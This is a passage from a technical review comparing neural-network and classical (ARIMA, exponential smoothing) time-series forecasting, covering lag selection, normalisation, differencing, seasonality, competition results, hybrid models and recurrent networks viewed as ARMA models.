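Here $\Delta$ means the change since the previous day. If B is 10 above A today, the right forecast is for B to fall by 3 relative to A tomorrow. A model that contains only recent daily changes cannot make this forecast, because differencing has removed the gap. A standard check for cointegration is to regress one series on the other and test the residuals for a unit root, with stricter thresholds than usual. If the series are cointegrated, the forecaster keeps the gap in the model alongside the changes. A forecaster using a neural network can add the gap as an input.

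### Choosing the window by validation

A network user typically trains the same network with windows of different lengths, such as 12, 24 and 48 values, and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. This replaces both the partial autocorrelation plot and AICc. AICc fails for the 113-parameter network described earlier. With 100 observations and 114 parameters, counting the noise variance, the denominator of the correction is −15, so the correction greatly lowers the score instead of penalizing the extra parameters.

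Validation can also find dependence that the plots miss, because autocorrelations measure only linear relationships. For example, let $y_t = e_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}e_{t-2}$, where the shocks $e_t$ are independent with mean zero. The autocorrelations of this series are zero at every nonzero lag, so its Box–Jenkins plots would look like those of white noise, but the product of the last two shocks helps to predict the next value.

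Choosing a window by validation score loses information about individual lags. The partial autocorrelations of the AR(1) series show that lag 2 adds nothing once lag 1 is in the model. A validation score shows only that one window did better than another, and the difference may come from the random starting weights. *Modelling Deterministic Seasonality with Artificial Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Kourentzes and Crone, 2010) cites a survey of 105 papers, 71% of which used trial and error to build their networks.

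Leites, Cerqueira and Soares (2024) provide the most direct test of lag selection for networks in *Lag Selection for Univariate Time Series Forecasting using Deep Learning*. They trained networks on many series at once, using 2,411 series from three benchmark collections. Lag windows that were much too short or much too long considerably increased the error. Choosing the window by cross-validation worked best, but simple rules of thumb did about as well.

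In an older study, *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tried windows of 2 to 32 months on US monthly series. For bookstore sales, errors were much larger when the window was shorter than a year. For total industrial production, a wider search found that 43 months was best, close to a 42-month cycle in the data. They seem to have chosen these windows by test error, so the exact lengths are not very reliable, but a window that covers the main cycle is a sensible starting point. An autocorrelation plot is a quick way to find that cycle.

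### Rescaling each window

The most common treatment of changing levels in today's networks is reversible instance normalisation, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022. It subtracts each window's own mean from its values and divides by the window's own standard deviation. The network forecasts in these scaled units, and the last step converts the forecast back:

$$\tilde x_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \hat y = \sigma_x f(\tilde x) + \mu_x$$

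Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the window x, and f is the network. The original version also includes a learned scale and shift.

The window 104, 106, 105, 108, 110 has a mean of 106.6 and a standard deviation of 2.41, so the network receives the scaled values −1.08, −0.25, −0.66, 0.58 and 1.41. If it outputs 0.17, reversing the scaling gives a forecast of 107.0. Scaling each window this way does part of the job of differencing, without a unit-root test. Even if the series drifts to a level outside the training data, the scaled inputs will still resemble those used in training.

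Instance normalisation removes the level of the series from the network's inputs. The windows 104, 106, 105, 108, 110 and 94, 96, 95, 98, 100 produce the same five scaled inputs. In the AR(1) example, with a long-run mean of 100, the right forecast is 107 after the first window, 3 below the last value, and 100 after the second, equal to the last value. A network with instance normalisation has to forecast the same change for both, so it must be wrong by at least 1.5 on one of them. On a random walk, the next change doesn't depend on the level, so removing the level does no harm.

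Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, compared this method with standard scaling, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all the training data. They used PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting, and tested it on later dates and on customers or sensors absent from the training set.

| Data | Past steps, steps ahead | Standard scaling | Window scaling |
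|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168, 24 | 23.55 | 0.59 |
| Electricity | 504, 504 | 23.04 | 0.87 |
| Solar | 168, 24 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Solar | 504, 504 | 3.59 | 2.06 |
| Traffic | 168, 24 | 6.51 | 7.27 |
| Traffic | 504, 504 | 6.99 | 8.26 |

*Mean squared error, without the learned scale and shift; lower is better.*

Much of the very large gain on electricity probably comes from differences in size between customers, which a single mean and standard deviation cannot account for. When Berthelier and colleagues tested on later dates for customers in the training set, the 24-step error fell from 20.56 to 4.91, a smaller but still large gain. On the traffic data, levels barely differ between sensors or over time, so scaling each window mostly discards information, and errors rise by 12% to 18%. The learned scale and shift made almost no difference. Computing the training loss in scaled units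 cut the 24-step electricity error from 0.93 to 0.59, perhaps because large customers then no longer dominate the loss.

An ablation in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) gave similarly mixed results. Instance normalisation improved a transformer called Crossformer on two standard benchmarks, but the models did better without it on two simulated chaotic systems.

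### Raw, detrended or differenced inputs

The older approach removes the trend and seasonality from the whole series before cutting it into windows. In 2005, it was unclear whether networks needed this, since a flexible enough network can in principle represent any trend or seasonal pattern. Zhang and Qi (2005) compared raw, detrended and deseasonalised inputs on simulated and real series, with seasonal ARIMA as the benchmark. The networks forecast poorly from raw data. Removing either the trend or the seasonality greatly reduced their errors, and removing both worked best.

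Taskaya-Temizel and Casey reran the forecasts for nine of the monthly series and quoted the earlier errors. Five are US retail series with 120 values each, and four are Federal Reserve production series with 384 to 660 values. The last 12 months were used for testing and the 12 before them for validation, and all forecasts were one step ahead. Zhang and Qi reported the best fit from 98 network designs with five random starts each.

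| Series | ARIMA | Network alone | Network combined with ARIMA | AR on differences (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 1,005 | 1,786 | 976 | 552 |
| Hardware | 100.7 | 105.1 | 49.2 | 25.8 |
| Clothing | 520 | 1,118 | 315 | 350 |
| Furniture | 124 | 227 | 99 | 180 |
| Bookstores | 98 | 170 | 89 | 111 |
| Durable goods | 5.61 | 5.98 | 3.63 | 2.72 |
| Fuels | 1.62 | 1.83 | 0.81 | 1.53 |
| Consumer goods | 3.96 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
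| Total production | 8.94 | 1.62 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

*Root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error); lower is better. The first three columns are the 2005 results.*

The network alone was less accurate than ARIMA on seven of the nine series. The combined version, which also used the Census Bureau's X-11 seasonal adjustment, was more accurate than ARIMA on all nine. However, the ARIMA benchmark was weak, since a plain AR model on differenced data, with its lags chosen by AICc, was more accurate on seven series. That AR model also did at least as well as the combined network on four. Preparing the data helped the networks a great deal, but a linear model on well-prepared data was often about as accurate.

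Taskaya-Temizel and Casey also compared two ways of removing the trend, differencing and subtracting a straight line. Averaged over 256 network designs, differencing gave lower errors on eight of the nine series. They explain that these networks need one or the other because the S-shaped functions in their hidden units flatten out for large inputs, so the network cannot follow a trend beyond the range of its training data. Many current networks use functions that keep rising on one side, but they still have no training examples at levels the series has not yet reached.

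*Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks* (Qi and Zhang, 2008) tested neural networks on eight kinds of simulated trend, with 100 series of each. Each series had 200 values for training, 25 for validation and 25 for testing. Differencing gave the best forecasts for six of the eight kinds, including two stationary ones with AR weights of 0.97 and 0.99, though its lead over raw data was often not statistically significant. Subtracting a straight line was clearly better only when the true trend was a straight line. On US gross national product from 1947 to 2001, differencing gave root mean squared errors 22% to 25% below those from raw data. Qi and Zhang concluded that network users need not worry about the weakness of unit-root tests and should simply difference the data.

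More recent evidence for other models suggests the opposite. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, tested ten options for preparing the data with five models (AR, ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a structural model and boosted decision trees) on 18 simulated processes, producing 35,099 forecasts. Always differencing raised the average MASE from 1.984 to 2.065, while subtracting a straight line lowered it to 1.811.

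Differencing reduces forecast accuracy when the trend is a fixed line with independent noise around it. If the line is known, the only forecast error is the next value's noise. Adding the average change to the last value also carries forward that value's noise, which doubles the error variance. Differencing also creates a negative correlation between neighbouring changes, with a theoretical value of −0.5, that a short window of lags can only partly exploit.

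But the 2026 result does not transfer directly to neural networks. Most of the models in the study already handle trends internally, and the ARIMA model differences the series once, so differencing beforehand means the series is differenced twice. For a network trained on a single series with a trend, differencing is still the better-supported default.

Malla and Hu also found that choosing the transformation with the lowest error on held-out data gave an average MASE of 1.508, against 1.789 for a rule based on unit-root tests. They warn that on a single short series the held-out period may be too short for this choice to be reliable.

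### Seasonality

Seasonality can be fixed or have a unit root, and the two call for different treatment. If the pattern is fixed, December is higher than the average month by the same amount every year. If it has a unit root, shocks change the pattern permanently, and last December is a better guide to the next than the average of all past Decembers. Seasonal differencing, which subtracts the value from the same month a year earlier, suits a pattern with a unit root, but it adds last year's noise to the forecast when the pattern is fixed.

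Kourentzes and Crone tested this by giving networks the seasonal information in several ways. They used eight simulated monthly series with fixed patterns and 60 real transport series that had passed tests for a fixed pattern.

| Method | Simulated series | Transport series |
|---|---|---|
| Network with average level of each calendar month | 1.44% | 16.70% |
| Network with 11 month indicators | 1.45% | 17.51% |
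| Network with lags, including lag 12 | 1.72% | 20.10% |
| Network on seasonal differences | 1.91% | 20.69% |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.52% | 17.64% |

*sMAPE on the test data; lower is better.*

Seasonal differencing was the worst choice on both sets, and a single extra input with each month's average was the best. They argue that the earlier debate about deseasonalising ignored the difference between the two kinds of pattern. By their account, *Time series forecasting using neural networks*, a 1999 study of 68 monthly series, found that networks did significantly worse without seasonal adjustment, but it did not separate the two kinds.

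Removing only one component can make forecasts worse. Suhartono and Subanar (2006), in *The Effect of Decomposition Method as Data Preprocessing on Neural Networks Model*, forecast two years of the classic airline passenger series. Their best network's mean squared error was 0.80 times ARIMA's on raw data, 2.76 times with only seasonality removed, and 0.38 times with both trend and seasonality removed. But they chose each network by its test error. With both components removed, the network that best fit the training data had 1.003 times ARIMA's error.

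### Classical tests as preparation for a network

A forecaster can still run the classical tests on the original series before training a network. For example, *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) describes using the ADF test to choose the smallest fractional order of differencing at which the test rejects a unit root, which is about 0.4 for the index. Differencing of order 0.4 subtracts 0.4 times the previous value, 0.12 times the one before, 0.064 times the one before that, and so on, so the result keeps more information about the level than ordinary differences do. In Malla and Hu's tests, which included no networks, fractional differencing did slightly worse than no preparation on simulated data (2.061 against 1.984) and slightly better on eight retail series (0.868 against 0.886).

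The autocorrelation plot is probably the most useful of these tools for someone using a neural network, because it is quick to compute and shows how far back the input window needs to reach. Cointegration tests are useful when the inputs include other trending series. Unit-root tests are least reliable for near-random walks, where deciding whether to difference is hardest, so they are best used to suggest options to compare on held-out data.

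AICc and the significance test for a single lag are not suited to neural networks, because both depend on a fitted model with few parameters and a known likelihood. To find out whether a lag improves a network's forecasts, the user has to retrain the network without that lag, preferably from several random starts, and compare the errors on held-out data.

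## Feed-forward networks fitted to one series

The simplest way to forecast with a neural network is to treat it like an ARIMA model, by preparing a single series, choosing a few lags and fitting the network to them. Researchers have done this since the 1980s, with mixed results at best. The networks were flexible enough, but most of the series were too short to estimate their many weights.

### A nonlinear autoregression

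A feed-forward network with p lags as inputs and one hidden layer of H units computes

$$\hat y_t = v_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, g\Big(w_{0j} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_{ij}\, y_{t-i}\Big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from lag i to hidden unit j, $w_{0j}$ is that unit's constant, $v_j$ is the weight from the unit to the output, $v_0$ is the output's constant, and g is the activation function. Older networks mostly used the logistic function, $g(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this model a nonlinear autoregression.

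If g simply returns its input, the formula becomes

$$\hat y_t = \Big(v_0 + \sum_j v_j w_{0j}\Big) + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\Big(\sum_j v_j w_{ij}\Big) y_{t-i}$$

This is an AR(p) model. For example, a network with one lag and two hidden units might have input weights of 0.5 and 2 and output weights of 1 and 0.1. The lag's total weight is then 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, as in the earlier AR(1) example. Infinitely many other combinations also give 0.7, so the extra weights do not make the model more flexible.

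A network with logistic units can end up nearly linear too, because the logistic function g(u) is almost straight near u = 0, where it is about 0.5 + u/4. At u = 0.5 this approximation gives 0.625 and the true value is 0.622, but at u = 3 it gives 1.25 and the true value is 0.953. If the weighted sums u stay close to zero, the fitted network is therefore close to a linear AR model.

A network with p lags and H hidden units has H(p + 2) + 1 parameters, because each hidden unit has p input weights, a constant and an output weight, and the output unit has its own constant. With five lags and eleven hidden units, the network has 78 parameters, while an AR(5) model with a constant has 6. A typical monthly series in forecasting tests has about 100 observations, which leaves about 95 training rows. That is about 16 rows per parameter for the AR model and 1.2 for the network.

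### The airline data

Chatfield (1993) asked in the editorial *Neural networks* whether networks were a breakthrough in forecasting or a passing fad. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield (1998) fitted many networks to the airline passenger series of 144 monthly totals from 1949 to 1960. They trained on the first 132 months and forecast the last 12. Their benchmark was Box and Jenkins' model for these data, which takes logarithms, differences the series monthly and yearly, and then needs only two moving-average parameters.

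| Model | Lags | Parameters | Training error | One-step test error | 12-month test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box–Jenkins | | 2 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Linear regression | 1, 12, 13 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Network, 1 hidden unit | 1, 12, 13 | 6 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Network, 2 hidden units | 1, 12 | 9 | 2.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Network, 2 hidden units | 1 to 4 | 13 | 7.74 | 1.03 | 58.52 |
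| Network, 4 hidden units | 1, 2, 12 | 21 | 1.91 | 1.03 | 6.82 |
| Network, 4 hidden units | 1 to 13 | 61 | 0.26 | 1.12 | 4.12 |

*Sums of squared errors, with passengers in hundreds of thousands; lower is better.*

The 61-parameter network fitted the training data best, with about a quarter of the Box–Jenkins model's error, but its 12-month test error was more than ten times larger. This network ranked best on the uncorrected Akaike criterion (AIC). The six-parameter network ranked best on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises parameters more heavily. The network with lags 1 to 4 did worst at 12 months because none of its inputs came from the same month a year earlier.

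Training was also unstable. Starting the nine-parameter network from different random weights led to seven different solutions, with 12-month errors from 0.33 to 0.44. The solution that fitted best did not forecast best. Because the results depended on the starting weights, Faraway and Chatfield refitted every network at least 50 times and kept the version with the lowest training error.

Several small networks forecast slightly better than the Box–Jenkins model over a 12-month test period, but so short a test is weak evidence. When Faraway and Chatfield held out 18 months instead, the multi-step error was 0.61 for the Box–Jenkins model and 1.33 for the best network.

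The most useful result is the plain linear regression. Its fitted equation was

$$\hat y_t = 0.03 + 0.78\,y_{t-1} + 1.07\,y_{t-12} - 0.84\,y_{t-13}$$

Because 0.78 × 1.07 is about 0.84, the equation's forecast is approximately 1.07 times the figure for the same month last year, plus 78% of the amount by which last month's figure exceeded 1.07 times its value a year earlier. Four parameters capture both the growth and the seasonal pattern, without logarithms. The better networks had learned roughly the same relationship. Their forecasts were close to linear over the range of the data because the weighted sums fell in the straight part of the logistic curve.

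### Early studies and competitions

Other early evidence was mixed. Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996), in *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, compared networks with six statistical methods on series from the first M competition and claimed that networks did significantly better. Faraway and Chatfield thought this might be overstated, since another study using some of the same data had found otherwise. They also cited a test on 296 short accounting series in which linear models did better. *Specifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Forecasting* reports that carefully specified networks beat statistical methods on a standard test set.

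Faraway and Chatfield criticized much of this literature. Many papers left out statistical benchmarks, gave too few details for readers to check the results, or did not clearly test on unseen data. One compared a network for sunspot numbers with an AR(2) model, which is generally agreed not to fit that series.

Open competitions avoid some of these problems because the organisers hold back the test data. The M3 competition, published in 2000, had 3,003 series and one neural network entry, an automated program called AutomatANN. Its average sMAPE was 14.1, against 15.5 for Naive 2, 14.0 for Box–Jenkins, 13.6 for damped-trend exponential smoothing (in which the trend gradually flattens) and 13.0 for Theta. The network's accuracy was average among the methods, and it took far more work than Theta.

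*Advances in forecasting with neural networks?* (Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos, 2011) reports on NN3, a rerun of M3 aimed at neural networks and similar methods. It attracted 59 submissions for two sets of monthly M3 series, one of 111 and one of 11. Only one network beat damped-trend smoothing on sMAPE, with 15.18 against 15.90, and it did worse on MASE, with 1.25 against 1.17. That entry used echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights and trained output weights. Theta did better than both on sMAPE, with 14.89.

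Several network entries beat the old AutomatANN, and echo state networks were the best method on the short seasonal series, which the organisers considered the hardest. Averaging forecasts also helped. *MLP ensembles improve long term prediction accuracy over single networks* (2011) describes an award-winning entry that trained 15 feed-forward networks on each series and used the median of their forecasts, so one bad set of starting weights had little effect.

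### The 2018 comparison on 1,045 series

In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues (2010) ran a larger test on the 1,045 monthly M3 series with more than 80 values. They set aside the last 18 months of each series, which left 63 to 108 values for training. A feed-forward network was the most accurate of the eight learning methods, but the test included no classical methods.

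Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, filled that gap. They kept the 1,045 series and the 18 held-out months, added a recurrent network and an LSTM to make ten learning methods, and compared these with eight classical ones. The feed-forward network had one hidden layer of 2N + 1 logistic units, where N was the number of lags. For each series, they used 10-fold cross-validation to choose one to five lags, so the largest network was the 78-parameter one above. They trained each network ten times and averaged the errors.

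They first tested ways to prepare the data for the feed-forward network. The Box–Cox transformation in the table is a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm.

| Preparation | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.15% | 0.67 |
| Box–Cox | 8.97% | 0.67 |
| Straight-line trend removed | 10.43% | 0.65 |
| Differencing | 11.87% | 0.86 |
| Seasonal adjustment | 8.16% | 0.57 |
| Box–Cox and seasonal adjustment | 7.96% | 0.56 |
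| Box–Cox, seasonal adjustment and straight-line trend removed | 8.39% | 0.55 |

*One-step forecasts over the 18 held-out months; lower is better.*

Seasonal adjustment helped most. Makridakis and colleagues used the last row for all the learning methods because it had the lowest MASE on the test months. Choosing it by test score should have favoured the network.

The poor result for differencing conflicts with the studies in the previous section. Ahmed and colleagues found an even larger effect, with differencing raising their feed-forward network's sMAPE from 8.6% to 17.9%. A network trained on differences could match the naive forecast by always predicting no change, and that forecast has an sMAPE of 8.6% on these series after seasonal adjustment. An error twice that size suggests that the networks overfitted badly or that something went wrong in turning changes back into levels, so these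 results are weak evidence against differencing itself.

With the data prepared, the classical methods won clearly.

| Method | Training error | One-step sMAPE | One-step MASE | 18-month sMAPE | 18-month MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2.30 | 7.12% | 0.47 | 11.26% | 0.92 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19% | 0.47 | 11.28% | 0.89 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 2.33 | 7.19% | 0.48 | 11.02% | 0.92 |
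| Theta | 2.36 | 7.23% | 0.48 | 10.89% | 0.90 |
| Naive 2 | 3.66 | 8.58% | 0.56 | 12.77% | 1.05 |
| Feed-forward, Bayesian | 2.11 | 8.17% | 0.53 | 12.09% | 0.93 |
| Feed-forward | 2.11 | 8.39% | 0.55 | 12.29% | 0.96 |
| Recurrent | 1.98 | 9.48% | 0.54 | | |
| Regression tree | 1.74 | 10.28% | 0.74 | | |
| LSTM | 1.84 | 11.67% | 0.72 | | |

*Training error is the mean squared error as a percentage of the squared mean of the series. The 18-month columns average over all 18 steps, with recursive forecasts for the networks. Lower is better.*

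In one-step-ahead forecasts, the feed-forward network's sMAPE was only 0.19 points below that of Naive 2, and eight of the ten learning methods did worse than Naive 2. The Bayesian network, which penalises large weights, did a little better than the feed-forward network. Even with the preprocessing that gave its lowest sMAPE, 7.96%, the feed-forward network would have done worse than every classical method except Naive 2.

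The gap is smaller on MASE. Over 18 months, the Bayesian network scored 0.93, slightly better than simple exponential smoothing (0.97) but worse than ARIMA (0.89). Makridakis and colleagues also tried feed-forward networks with 18 outputs and a separate network for each month ahead. Both were less accurate than recursion, with sMAPEs of 13.49% and 12.77% respectively.

The feed-forward network, the recurrent network, the tree and the LSTM all had lower training errors than ARIMA but higher forecast errors, a sign of overfitting. Makridakis and colleagues point out that automatic ARIMA chooses its terms with a criterion that penalises extra parameters, while their feed-forward network had no comparable safeguard against fitting noise. Its training ended after at most 500 iterations.

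### Limits of the 2018 comparison

According to the paper's abstract, classical methods dominate machine learning at every horizon, but the experiment supports a narrower claim because each network was trained on only one short series. On the shortest series, a network with five lags had 58 training rows for its 78 parameters. No feed-forward network took more than the past five months as input, so the trend and seasonal adjustments had to capture any slower pattern.

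The recurrent results are even less informative. The researchers used linear activations throughout the recurrent network, so its forecast was a weighted sum of past values. This made it a linear model fitted by a slow and unreliable method, and its score can't show whether nonlinear recurrence helps. The LSTM had nonlinear gates, but both networks used three inputs and six hidden units for every series because choosing a design for each one would have taken too long.

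Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge that longer or more nonlinear series might give different results, and that M3 consists mostly of business and economic data. They are less careful when they quote Ahmed and colleagues as calling past comparisons of networks and linear methods "somewhat mixed", because the same sentence goes on to say that networks tended to do better overall.

A small, lightly tuned network trained on about 100 monthly values usually forecasts worse than exponential smoothing or ARIMA. Later improvements came largely from training one network on many series.

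### Fitting a network to ARIMA residuals

Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, proposed dividing the work between the two kinds of model. The hybrid treats the series as a linear part plus a nonlinear part. The forecaster fits an ARIMA model, computes its residuals $r_t = y_t - \hat L_t$, where $\hat L_t$ is the ARIMA forecast, and trains a network to predict each residual from the q before it:

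$$\hat r_t = f(r_{t-1}, \dots, r_{t-q}), \qquad \hat y_t = \hat L_t + \hat r_t$$

If the ARIMA forecast is 107 and the network predicts a residual of −0.8, the hybrid forecast is 106.2. Residuals can look like white noise and still be partly predictable, as in the earlier series built from products of past shocks.

Zhang found that the hybrid beat both of its parts on yearly sunspot numbers, yearly counts of trapped Canadian lynx and the weekly pound–dollar exchange rate. Büyükşahin and Ertekin (2018) repeated the comparison in *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data*, averaging the results of the network-based methods over 50 runs.

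| Series | Test values | ARIMA | Network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 67 | 307.0 | 353.1 | 289.3 |
| Lynx (logarithms) | 14 | 0.0231 | 0.0241 | 0.0173 |
| Pound–dollar rate (logarithms) | 52 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 3.45 |

*Mean squared error of one-step forecasts; exchange-rate figures in units of 0.00001. Lower is better.*

The hybrid's error was 6% lower than ARIMA's on sunspots, 25% lower on lynx and 2% lower on the exchange rate. The one large gain, on lynx, was measured on only 14 test values.

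Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested the hybrid on the nine US retail and production series from the previous section, with an AR model as the linear part. By their count, an AR model or a network alone beat the hybrid on five of the nine, though two of those were near-ties. Where the hybrid won, its lead over the best single model was at most 2.4%. On total retail sales, its error was 32% higher than the AR model's. They picked the best of 256 network designs by test error, which should have helped the hybrid.

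A hybrid can be less accurate than the AR model alone, as the retail result shows. The AR model's residuals there were mostly random, and the network's predictions of them were less accurate than a constant prediction of zero. If the residuals are pure noise with a standard deviation of 10 and the network's predictions of them have a standard deviation of 5, adding those predictions raises the error variance from 100 to 125. Before using a hybrid, a forecaster should check on held-out data that the network predicts the residuals more accurately than a constant zero does.

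The hybrid also assumes that the series is the sum of its linear and nonlinear parts. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey point out that the parts may combine in other ways, such as by multiplication. Büyükşahin and Ertekin drop this assumption. They use a moving average to split the series into a smooth part and a remainder, forecast the smooth part with ARIMA, and feed that forecast, past values and past remainders into a network. Their method had the lowest squared error on all three series in the table, with an error of 194.3 for sunspots.

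They then report much larger gains from first splitting each series into several smoother ones by a technique called empirical mode decomposition. On the exchange rate, this cut ARIMA's MASE from 1.10 to 0.37. That is hard to believe for a series so close to a random walk that the best ARIMA model was itself a random walk. Leakage is a likely explanation if they decomposed the whole series before splitting it into training and test periods. A 2017 paper reported suspiciously accurate forecasts from using a similar technique on stock prices, which prompted Makridakis and colleagues to start their own comparison. They could not get the information they needed to replicate the paper's results.

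*Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) reverses the hybrid's order, using a network for the relationship between the inputs and the target and then an ARMA model (ARIMA without the differencing) for the errors. In simulations, this method forecast more accurately than networks that received extra lags as inputs. But the simulated data came from this kind of model, so some advantage was to be expected.

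### When nonlinearity pays on one series

A nonlinear model forecasts better than a linear one only if capturing the shape of the relationship reduces error more than estimating the extra parameters increases it. Both effects can be estimated roughly. In the earlier example, the series falls back quickly from highs and recovers slowly from lows. Suppose the next value averages 0.3 times the current one above the mean and 0.9 times below it, with values measured as distances from the mean, and the current value is equally often −10, 0 or 10. The right forecasts are −9, 0 and 3. The best straight line gives −8, −2 and 4, which adds an average squared error of only 2, even though the true relationship has a sharp bend. If the noise variance is 25, a perfect nonlinear model reduces the average squared error from 27 to 25, or about 7%.

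As a rule of thumb for least squares, each estimated parameter adds the noise variance divided by the number of training rows to the expected squared error. A network with one lag and two hidden units has 7 parameters, 5 more than an AR(1) model, so it needs about 60 rows to match that model's accuracy. If a 78-parameter network made the same gain over an AR(5) model, it would need about 900 rows to match it. The rule is crude for networks, since penalising large weights or stopping training early reduces the added error, but it explains why a network can forecast better than an AR model on a long series and worse on a monthly one.

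Results from long series are consistent with this. The Santa Fe competition of the early 1990s used series with several thousand observations, and most of the series were clearly nonlinear. According to Faraway and Chatfield, networks generally did well. The exception was an exchange-rate series, on which a network did no better than a random walk.

Recent simulations also show that the benefit of a nonlinear model depends on the process. *A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) tested an autoregression that replaces the weighted sum of lags with fitted curves. Ordinary ARIMA was more accurate on a linear process and a seasonal sine wave, and the nonlinear version was much better on a strongly nonlinear process. But in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026), a linear model had slightly lower error than a network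 (0.470 against 0.479) even on a simulated nonlinear series. On a linear AR(3) series, the network's error was 9% higher than the linear model's.

Transforming the data can also remove the nonlinearity. Seasonal swings that grow with the level of a series are nonlinear in the raw data, but taking logarithms makes them roughly constant in size, so a linear model can handle them. Faraway and Chatfield give this as the reason networks fitted to the logged airline series were unlikely to improve on a linear model.

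Even where real nonlinearity remains, a simpler model than a network may be enough. Faraway and Chatfield fitted a separate smooth curve for each lag to the sunspot series, and the curves looked like two straight lines joined in the middle. That shape suggested a threshold model, which switches between two AR models depending on whether a past value is above or below a cutoff. With two lags in each part, the model has six weights and a cutoff, and a forecaster can see from the weights how the series behaves on each side.

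## Recurrent networks and moving-average terms

A feed-forward network can use older values only if the forecaster lengthens its window, and each extra lag adds one weight per hidden unit. A recurrent network avoids these extra weights by carrying a hidden state from step to step. The moving-average terms in an ARMA model also carry information from older values without extra lags, and the simplest recurrent network is an ARMA model.

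### The recurrent update

With d hidden units, the hidden state $h_t$ is a list of d numbers, and the update and the forecast are

$$h_t = g(W h_{t-1} + u\,y_t + b), \qquad \hat y_{t+1} = v_0 + v^\top h_t$$

Here W is a d-by-d table of weights from the old state to the new one, u holds the weights on the new value, b and $v_0$ are constants, and v holds the output weights. The function g is usually the logistic curve or the hyperbolic tangent, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Because the network uses the same weights at every step, its number of parameters does not depend on how many past values it uses. A recurrent network with 8 units has 89 parameters, against 113 for the feed-forward network with 12 lags and 8 units.

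*Expressivity of Hidden Markov Chains vs. Recurrent Neural Networks* (Desbouvries, Petetin and Salaün, 2022) describes a recurrent network's state as a summary of all observations so far, so the state need not hold any particular past value. A forecast from a sliding window, by contrast, ignores everything before the window. In practice the difference is often smaller, because forecasters commonly train recurrent networks on windows too and reset the state to zero at the start of each one. The network then has fewer weights than a feed-forward network with a long window, but it uses no earlier observations.

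### ARMA(1,1) as a recurrent cell

An ARMA(1,1) model has one autoregressive and one moving-average term. With values measured as distances from the mean,

$$y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + e_t + \theta e_{t-1}$$

The best guess for the next shock is zero, so the forecast is $\phi y_t + \theta e_t$. The latest shock is the latest value minus its forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$. Substituting gives

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \phi y_t + \theta (y_t - \hat y_t) = (\phi + \theta)\, y_t - \theta\, \hat y_t$$

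This is the recurrent update with one hidden unit and no constants or nonlinearity. The hidden state is the forecast, the weight on the new value is $\phi + \theta$, and the recurrent weight is $-\theta$. In *ParaRNN*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation for several series at once and note that any ARMA model fits this form if the state is large enough. The linear recurrent network in the 2018 comparison therefore belonged to the same family as ARIMA.

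With $\phi = 0.6$ and $\theta = 0.4$, the two weights are 1 and −0.4. Suppose the first forecast is 0 and the series then takes the values 10, 5 and 8. The forecasts after each value are 10, then 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 1, then 8 − 0.4 × 1 = 7.6. Writing the recursion out in terms of past values gives

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.4\,y_{t-1} + 0.16\,y_{t-2} - 0.064\,y_{t-3} + \dots$$

and 8 − 0.4 × 5 + 0.16 × 10 is again 7.6. For a second step ahead, recursive forecasting gives 7.6 − 0.4 × 7.6 = 4.56. That is 0.6 × 7.6, exactly the ARMA forecast.

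The cell therefore represents infinitely many lags with two weights. The saving in parameters is modest in this example, because the weight has shrunk to about −0.01 by lag 6 and an AR model with five or six lags would forecast almost as well. Recurrence saves more in simple exponential smoothing, which is the same cell with weights $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the lag weights take about 90 lags to fall to 1% of the first one.

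A forecaster can also recover the classical coefficients from a linear cell. The sum of its two weights is $\phi$, and the recurrent weight with its sign changed is $\theta$. The forecaster can then use these coefficients to compute the autocorrelations and the effect of a shock over time. With a nonlinear g, the effect of a past value depends on the state at the time, so no single pair of numbers describes it.

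Cai and colleagues try to recover some of this for larger networks. They show that the dynamics of a linear recurrent state break down into geometric decays, which need one hidden unit each, and fading waves, which need two. A pair of units that turns by 30 degrees and shrinks by 5% at each step, for example, produces a wave that repeats every 12 steps and keeps 54% of its height after each cycle. Their network runs many small recurrent networks side by side so that a user can inspect each one separately. It performed about as well as ordinary recurrent networks on three tasks.

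### Invertibility

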